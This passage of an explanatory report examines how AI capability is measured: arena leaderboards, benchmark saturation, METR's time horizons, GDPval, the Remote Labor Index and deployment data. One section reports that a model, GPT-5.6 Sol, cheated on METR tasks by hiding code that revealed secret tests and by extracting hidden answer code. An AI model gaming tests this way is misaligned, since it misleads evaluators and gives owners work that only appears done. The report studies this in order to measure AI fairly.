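If the versions really differ, part of the gain from picking the highest scorer is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 1,000 votes. The highest of 27 scores would then be about 46 points above the average, of which 35 points would be a real advantage with voters and 11 would be luck. Arena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model. But a rival that tests only one version cannot pick the best of several, and may rank lower even if its models are better on average.

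Arena had first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, because companies can test dozens of versions and choose which to release once they know the scores. He also thought the unpublished scores would help the public judge how well a company builds models.

### Llama 4 and the taste of voters

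Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised that one of its models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena. The ranked version was "experimental" and differed from the model people could download. The experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It fell to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting. LMArena then tested the standard version, which came 32nd.

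LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to people. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained on test sets. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

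Luck can explain only a small part of the gap between second and 32nd place. Most of the gap probably came from tuning the model to voters' taste. More votes would not have corrected that, because voters did prefer the experimental version. Its high rank misled readers, who took it as evidence about the model they could download and about ability more generally.

Companies can also train on prompts from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on data mixes that differed only in the share taken from LMArena, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the training brought no general improvement. Arena points out that an AI judge, not human voters, graded the ArenaHard answers, so the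 experiment doesn't show how many rating points such training would add on the site itself. Large companies have more opportunity to train this way, since Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

The rules LMArena published in September 2025 let any company test several versions of a model before release. If the site collected votes on a model before its release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which reduces the effect of luck. Companies can still choose the version that voters like best, and the site still shares results for unreleased versions only with the company that made them.

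### Problems across many benchmarks

Bean and colleagues' review suggests that many benchmarks have weak evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they claim to. The review found such evidence in 53.4% of articles, and even that figure is generous because it includes articles that merely suggest their design better reflects what users want. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and 27% rely at least partly on items chosen because they were easy to obtain. Almost half of the definitions in the reviewed articles were of disputed concepts.

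Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 as saturated. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap to get R, then calculate a saturation index:

S = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap, and close to 0 when the gap is clear. When calculating the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. Their method counts the 500 questions as about 22 and gives an index of 0.85, which they call high saturation. Counting all 500 would give 0.02, which they call low.

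Their own checks confirm that this choice matters. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the count of 29. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to conclude that it doesn't help.

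Private benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and Epoch AI keeps most of them private. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer key marks a model down for being right, as an unfair software test does. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50, and scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

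### Which errors an average removes

Averaging many benchmarks reduces independent errors. If luck typically moves a model's score on each benchmark by 3 points up or down, it moves the average of 16 benchmarks by only 3/√16, or 0.75 points. But if a company runs every benchmark five times and reports only the best run, both the individual scores and their average will be about 3.5 points too high.

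Averaging several benchmarks only partly corrects for unfair tests. Different benchmarks penalise different models, so some of the ranking errors cancel out. But an unfair test can only lower a score, so the average stays too low even if more benchmarks of the same kind are added.

Training for one popular test has little effect on a broad average. But as with Epoch's index, averaging cannot remove contamination that many of the benchmarks share, or the effect of training for all the benchmarks.

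### What the remedies cost

Secret questions reduce contamination, but they prevent outsiders from finding mistakes. Engineers could audit both SWE-bench sets because the tasks were public. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) groups LMArena with companies such as Scale AI that write their own private tests, because all of them hide part of the evaluation. Readers have to trust the organisation that runs the test. Secrecy also doesn't stop developers from training on similar questions, as happened with ARC-AGI.

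Another remedy is to keep replacing the questions, as LMArena does by letting visitors write them. But many of these questions aren't new, because people ask the same things. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

New questions also make it harder to compare results over time. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that left the site early was rated on a different mix of languages than later models. Voters' standards may change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* uses LMArena to study whether they are rising, partly because many models on the site are fixed versions, which cannot have got worse if their votes become less favourable.

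Independent runs, like those of CAIS, prevent selective reporting, but they cost money and don't fix faults in the benchmark itself. Evaluators also make mistakes. Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reports that when it began to accept them, its Intelligence Index score for Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from the same family as Maverick, rose from 36 to 43.

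The most direct remedy is to check the questions, but this takes a lot of work. Reviewing each of 1,699 tasks three times took 5,097 reviews, and the resulting set of 500 still had at least 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI says AI agents now make such checks much more practical. But in its audit of SWE-bench Pro, both the agents and the engineers examined only the 286 tasks that the automated filter had flagged, so the 30% estimate excludes any faulty tasks the filter missed.

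## Tests made from real work: METR's time horizon, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

SWE-bench tasks come from real programming work, but fixing bugs is a small part of the work people do. Three other tests cover longer or more varied jobs. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete. OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals from 44 occupations. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on whole freelance projects.

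These tests lie between benchmarks and deployment data. Their tasks come from real jobs or imitate them, but the testers choose the tasks, supply the files and grade the results, whereas someone using a model at work has to decide what to ask for and deal with the consequences of any mistakes. Tests can show what a model can do sooner than deployment data can. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and other inventions took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth lag behind what a technology can do.

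### Measuring tasks by how long people take

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. A person needs nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies. Software scores every task.

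To find these times, METR had skilled professionals attempt the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. It combines the times for each task with a geometric mean, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the two sets of longer tasks succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite lack usable timings and have an expert's value instead.

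Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives a probability of one half when t equals h. Unlike Epoch, METR measures difficulty by human time, so its results are in minutes and hours.

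Suppose the best fit for some model is h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success four times out of five. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, log₂(60/t) must be 1.39/0.6, or 2.31, which makes t about 12 minutes. This is a fifth of the 50% horizon, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A model that sometimes completes a long task may therefore be unreliable at much shorter ones.

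METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time human experts take to complete it, not the time the model takes. A model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, but it would fail at about half of such tasks.

These are some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
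| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The table combines results from different versions of METR's method. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and the table's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate it. Both changes are small compared with the growth from four minutes to at least 16 hours in three years.

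Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon is also closely correlated with Epoch's index.

### A model that solves the longest tasks, or cheats on them

METR estimates a model's 50% horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If the model solves most of the longest tasks in the suite, that length is beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumption that success rates keep following the same curve. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, so it gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

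In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a second problem. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate varied enormously with how it counted those attempts:

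| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is almost six years of full-time work.

A hypothetical example shows how moderate cheating can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in 8, fails in 6 and cheats in 6. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 57% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. With the slope from the earlier example, those rates correspond to horizons of about 10, 22 and 43 hours. The differences are even larger near the ceiling of the suite, where few other results constrain the curve.

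Each rule also assumes something about what the model would have done if it had not cheated. Counting a cheat as a success assumes the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a failure assumes the model could not, which may be false if cheating was merely easier. Leaving the attempt out assumes the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder for it than others of the same length. Leaving out these attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

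The normal rule is the most sensible for someone who wants to know how much work the model will deliver, since a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is useless to its owner. The resulting figure is more like a lower bound on what the model is capable of. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* likewise noted that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

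METR adds that the wording of the prompt and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. Another evaluator who used different wording might therefore get a different time horizon for the same model and tasks.

### What the hours mean

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 by refitting METR's data for 26 models with a curve that could bend. They found that difficulty rises steadily with human time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. So a model needs to improve much less to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

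Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era, and the new horizon estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

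Their statistical model also estimates each AI's general ability at the tasks, on a scale with no natural unit. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of software ability even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each one as exact, although it may come from only a few people and excludes everyone who failed. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling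 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

Kwa and colleagues had also said they trusted the trend more than any single horizon. "Two hours of human work" is ambiguous because the time depends on who does the work. In one of their experiments, on a small set of changes to METR's internal software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for a skilled newcomer, and a maintainer might do the same job in 7 to 24 minutes.

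### GDPval: a blind comparison with professionals

Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and, within each, chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, who include compliance officers, film editors, social workers and estate agents, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

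Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, drawing on work they had done. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, which might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck, a legal document or a video. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, though some take weeks.

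Another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled answers, including one by a person. A comparison takes over an hour on average. In the main experiment, each model produced three answers to each of the 220 public tasks, and three people graded each answer. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the model's answer to be as good as the person's or better.

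Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original GDPval results of October 2025, with 47.6%. By December, GPT-5.2 had a reported score of 70.9%, a figure that Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*. Updated results later put the best model at roughly 74%.

Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score more than 50%. If two equally good workers each won 40% of comparisons and tied in the other 20%, each would score 60%. On that assumption, Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% was about 12 points short of equalling the professionals. A score of 74% doesn't mean that a model could do 74% of anyone's job, because the test includes only tasks that a person can complete alone at a computer from written instructions.

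### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork and added a smaller number from elsewhere. After removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects, most of which they keep secret. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the product the freelancer delivered. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animation, music and data analysis. They took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours, and their median price was $200.

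One brief is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring from a photo and specifications, but with a different cut of stone, and to produce realistic images of it in two colours of gold. Another is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice.

Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as fulfilling the brief at least as well. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

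The Remote Labor Index paper reports that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgements were good, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

The best system automated 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and the record has since risen quickly:

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
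|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from the leaderboard of the 10th, as reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%. They completed 51 and 50 of the 240 projects, a difference of one. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is far too large to be luck.

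Some of the rise since 2025 is due to better harnesses. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the July setup, in which a model could use more than 30 professional applications and work for up to 24 hours on a project. A second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. Claude Opus 4.6 set the previous published record, 4.17%, in a different harness. Because that model was not rerun in the July setup, it is unclear how much of the increase to 15.8% came from the newer model.

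### Why the two tests disagreed

By October 2025, GDPval had reported that AI nearly matched professionals, while the RLI had reported that it could do almost none of their work, even though both papers tested systems of about the same generation.

Task length cannot be the main reason for the difference in results unless it affects success very differently on GDPval. The average RLI project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI doesn't fall as human time rises, and if anything rises slightly. Models failed some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time, but took only minutes to finish some illustration and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

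The kind of work matters more. People in GDPval's occupations mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle well. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately included much more design, audio, video and engineering in the Remote Labor Index. To make a 3D model of a house, an AI system has to operate specialised software and check the result from every side, and in 2025 AI systems were poor at both.

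The grading also differs, though less than it seems. Both tests use a human product as the standard and count a tie as a success. But GDPval graders only have to say which product they prefer, and a person's spreadsheet may have faults too. RLI evaluators also have to decide whether a client would accept the work, and one unusable file may be enough for a rejection.

This makes the automation rate very sensitive to small weaknesses. Suppose a project has ten parts and every one has to be acceptable. If a system gets each part right 70% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 3% of projects. At 90% per part, it completes 35%. Real projects aren't this simple, but the calculation shows how a system can produce a lot of good work and still score near zero, and why its score can then rise so fast. Welingelichte Kringen reports that projects whose many files have to fit together,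 such as building plans, remain among the hardest.

The two results of 2025 were therefore compatible. Mazeika and colleagues take GDPval as evidence that AI could help people with parts of their work, which is different from completing whole projects without help. The gap between the results is still relevant to measuring general intelligence, because a system as versatile as a person would not have done so well in one set of professions and so badly in another.

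### Tidy tasks

All three tests provide complete instructions and files. Real work often starts with a vague request, and finding out what the client wants can be a large part of the job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the RLI to correlate with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

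The testers' own data support the objection. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval requests, performance fell. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones.

Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. If that holds more widely, tidy tasks overstate what models can do today but don't distort the trend. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* points out that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, works best on tasks like these, so companies can improve a model at them much more easily than at tasks whose results are hard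 to judge.

METR has begun to test work of the second kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update on capabilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

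Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. According to him, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This record covers only four months at one company, and the work differs from METR's tasks in more than tidiness. Still, it is a reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of job one can give a model at work.

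### Software and everything else

METR chose tasks that would indicate whether AI could speed up AI research, so its suite consists mostly of software work. The method depends on a link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI, which is strong in that suite but often weak elsewhere. METR found a low correlation for questions about videos, and the RLI results showed no decline in AI performance as tasks got longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar finding from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which uses over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the economy.

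Outside software, a single time horizon would hide the differences that matter most, and the Center for AI Safety decided not to publish one for the RLI. A person who can do a difficult two-hour job can usually do an easy ten-hour one, given the time. The ten-hour job may be even easier for a model if it just involves a lot of typing, but the same model may be unable to do a thirty-second job that requires hearing a wrong note.

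GDPval and the RLI are better evidence of breadth, but they leave out physical labour and nearly all dealings with other people, and therefore most of what a nurse, builder or teacher does. The RLI's 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Zhu looked for an ability specific to economic benchmarks, including GDPval, and found mixed results, so a test that covers more occupations may not measure anything that academic benchmarks miss.

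### Graders who like polish

Human graders may favor polished work over accurate work. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude came first. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a general prompt to check its files for errors, including by viewing them as images. This removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. That change and other formatting improvements raised the share of comparisons GPT-5 won by five percentage points.

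Appearance is a legitimate part of the job, since a client who pays for a presentation can reasonably reject one with text running off the slide. The experts also had over an hour for each comparison, and their written reasons most often concerned failures to follow instructions. Still, they agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the results depend a lot on individual taste. The comparison also wasn't perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok's outputs occasionally included its name.

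Polished work is most misleading when its faults are hidden. One RLI project called for realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator would notice only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older systems, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. Automatic grading may be good enough for comparing models but not for estimating how much work they can do. Newer models may also be better at producing work that only looks finished.

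### Long projects and unfamiliar ones

All three tests have few tasks that take a person more than a week, although many real jobs last for months. Longer tasks are hard to add mainly because timing people on them takes so much skilled work. Having four people attempt each of 20 new 160-hour tasks would take METR 12,800 hours of it, about five times the total for all the timings in the original suite. In the November update, METR relied on estimates of how long its longest tasks would take people. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the link between time and difficulty may also change beyond 30 hours, in which case a 100-hour horizon would not mean what one would expect from the shorter tasks.

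The tests also don't measure how well a system learns something new, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. A model may do well on an accountant's task in GDPval because it was trained on millions of spreadsheets, and keeping the projects secret, as the RLI does, doesn't rule out this explanation.

The designers set out to measure useful work, and an employer has little reason to care whether competence comes from learning quickly or from vast preparation. The difference matters when the work changes. A new employee who needs help with the first project usually needs less with the tenth, because by then they know the software, the client and their own common mistakes. In these tests, a model starts every task afresh, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it could improve in the same way.

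## What real-world use shows about general capability

Unlike tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, deployment data come from people using AI for their own purposes. Researchers gather these data in three main ways: they analyse usage records (logs of what people ask a system to do), run field experiments that randomly assign which tools people work with, and collect outcome statistics, such as how much software programmers release after they start using AI.

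Data from real-world use cover far more kinds of work than any test. Anthropic found over 3,000 different work tasks in one week of conversations with its Claude models. Mistakes also have real consequences, since a company that ships faulty code has to answer to its customers. And people run into problems that no test writer thought of. For example, coding benchmarks leave out the step where a colleague approves a change, so their results didn't show that AI would produce code faster than people could check it.

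Nobody controls what goes into data from real-world use. In a post about its survey of AI use, METR (2026) says that evidence from broad deployment is cheap and far-reaching but typically suffers from selection effects, meaning that the people and tasks in it are not a random sample.

### Usage records: the Anthropic Economic Index

For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer site, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. To protect privacy, Anthropic has Claude read the conversations and answer set questions about them. Claude matches each one to a task in O*NET, a US database of what workers in each occupation do, and estimates how long a person would need without AI. It also judges whether the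 conversation succeeded and rates its own autonomy, meaning how much it decided for itself, from 1 to 5. Translating a paragraph into French rates low on autonomy even if the user hands over the whole job, because it leaves Claude few decisions.

Anthropic checked these ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback. It claims only that the ratings are "directionally accurate", so comparisons between tasks are more reliable than the exact ratings. Claude also judges success from the conversation alone, so a spreadsheet task can count as a success even if the user later finds an error and fixes it by hand.

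By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of conversations on Claude.ai and 49% of API records. Success fell as tasks got longer, as it does in METR's tests. In the API data, the success rate fell to 50% for tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, was about 2 hours. On Claude.ai, the rate fell so slowly that Anthropic had to extrapolate to estimate the 50% point, which was about 19 hours.

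The gap between 3.5 hours on the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai probably comes mainly from how the work is done and recorded, rather than from the models. On Claude.ai, people can break a long job into steps, notice a mistake and ask for a correction. An API record contains one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. The 19-hour figure therefore describes what a person and Claude can do together.

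Usage records can also measure breadth. In 49% of occupations, people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, but a task can appear in the logs even if Claude usually fails at it. Anthropic therefore calculates *effective coverage* by multiplying the share of working time each task takes by Claude's success rate on it, then adding up the results. Suppose a clerk's job has nine tasks and people use Claude for two of them. One takes 60% of the clerk's time and has an 80% success rate, and the other takes 5% and has a 60% success rate. Claude covers 22% of the tasks, but its effective coverage is 0.6 × 80% + 0.05 × 60%, or 51%. Data entry workers rank near the top because Claude often succeeds at a task that takes up much of their time. Microbiologists rank lower than their number of covered tasks would suggest, because their most time-consuming work is in the laboratory.

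Even effective coverage doesn't show that Claude is doing the job. For example, Anthropic concedes that when a conversation matches the task of giving a lecture, it is unclear how much less time teachers spend lecturing.

For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations daily and classifying what each one produced. It identified an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%) or a document (15%). Sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, scored 0.37 points higher on the autonomy scale than ordinary chats, and the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet models. About two thirds of the 0.37-point difference came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single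 human prompt. A rise in autonomy over time could therefore mean that people have moved to a different product, with no change in what the model can do.

Inferring a weakness from low use is just as risky. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions, although the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. This difference may arise because Claude is worse at coming up with ideas, or because scientists prefer to come up with their own.

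### Why a better model can have a lower success rate

People learn what a model can do and change what they ask of it. In this invented example, a company replaces an old model with a new one that is better at everything:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 40% | 60% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 60% |
| Success overall | 80% | 74% |

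The old model's overall success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, and the new model's is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%. The rate fell because users, encouraged by the better model, tripled the share of hard tasks. With the old mix of tasks, the new model would have scored 88%.

An analyst who knows which tasks are hard can correct for this by comparing the models separately on hard and easy tasks. The categories in real logs are too broad for that. "Debugging" in O*NET, for example, can mean correcting one line or reorganising a whole program, and users may bring harder versions of a task under the same label. Anthropic warns that its success curves might not improve when its models do.

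There is good evidence that users sort tasks this way. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that paying Claude.ai users, who could choose any class of model, used Opus, then the most capable, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones. A raw comparison of success rates would understate Opus's ability because it gets harder work. If people bring only tasks they expect to go well, however, the success rate will overstate how well the model would do on a random sample of their work.

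The user's skill matters too. Conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing people on the same narrow tasks, and about 4 after also controlling for model, country and type of use. Long-standing users may have learned to write better prompts, but survivorship bias could also explain the gap if people who got poor results left.

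The number of people who use a model depends on more than the model's ability and the users' skill. Across countries, 1% higher income per person is associated with 0.7% more use of Claude per person. Danes use it about twice as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, though the models are the same everywhere. Price can lead users to choose a weaker model, and a privacy rule can keep a hospital out of the data. Many people also stick with whichever model the site offers first out of habit. The pace of adoption is therefore weak evidence of whether capability is growing.

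### Field experiments with programmers

An experiment can randomize when people may use AI instead of leaving the choice to them. In a METR trial with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). A benchmark of isolated coding problems would not have predicted this slowdown.

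METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results suggest that AI had begun to save time, although both intervals include zero. But METR considers the new data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

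Leaving out just a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but 2 hours with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 hours with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, it will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting for one, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

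Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for the tasks people submit.

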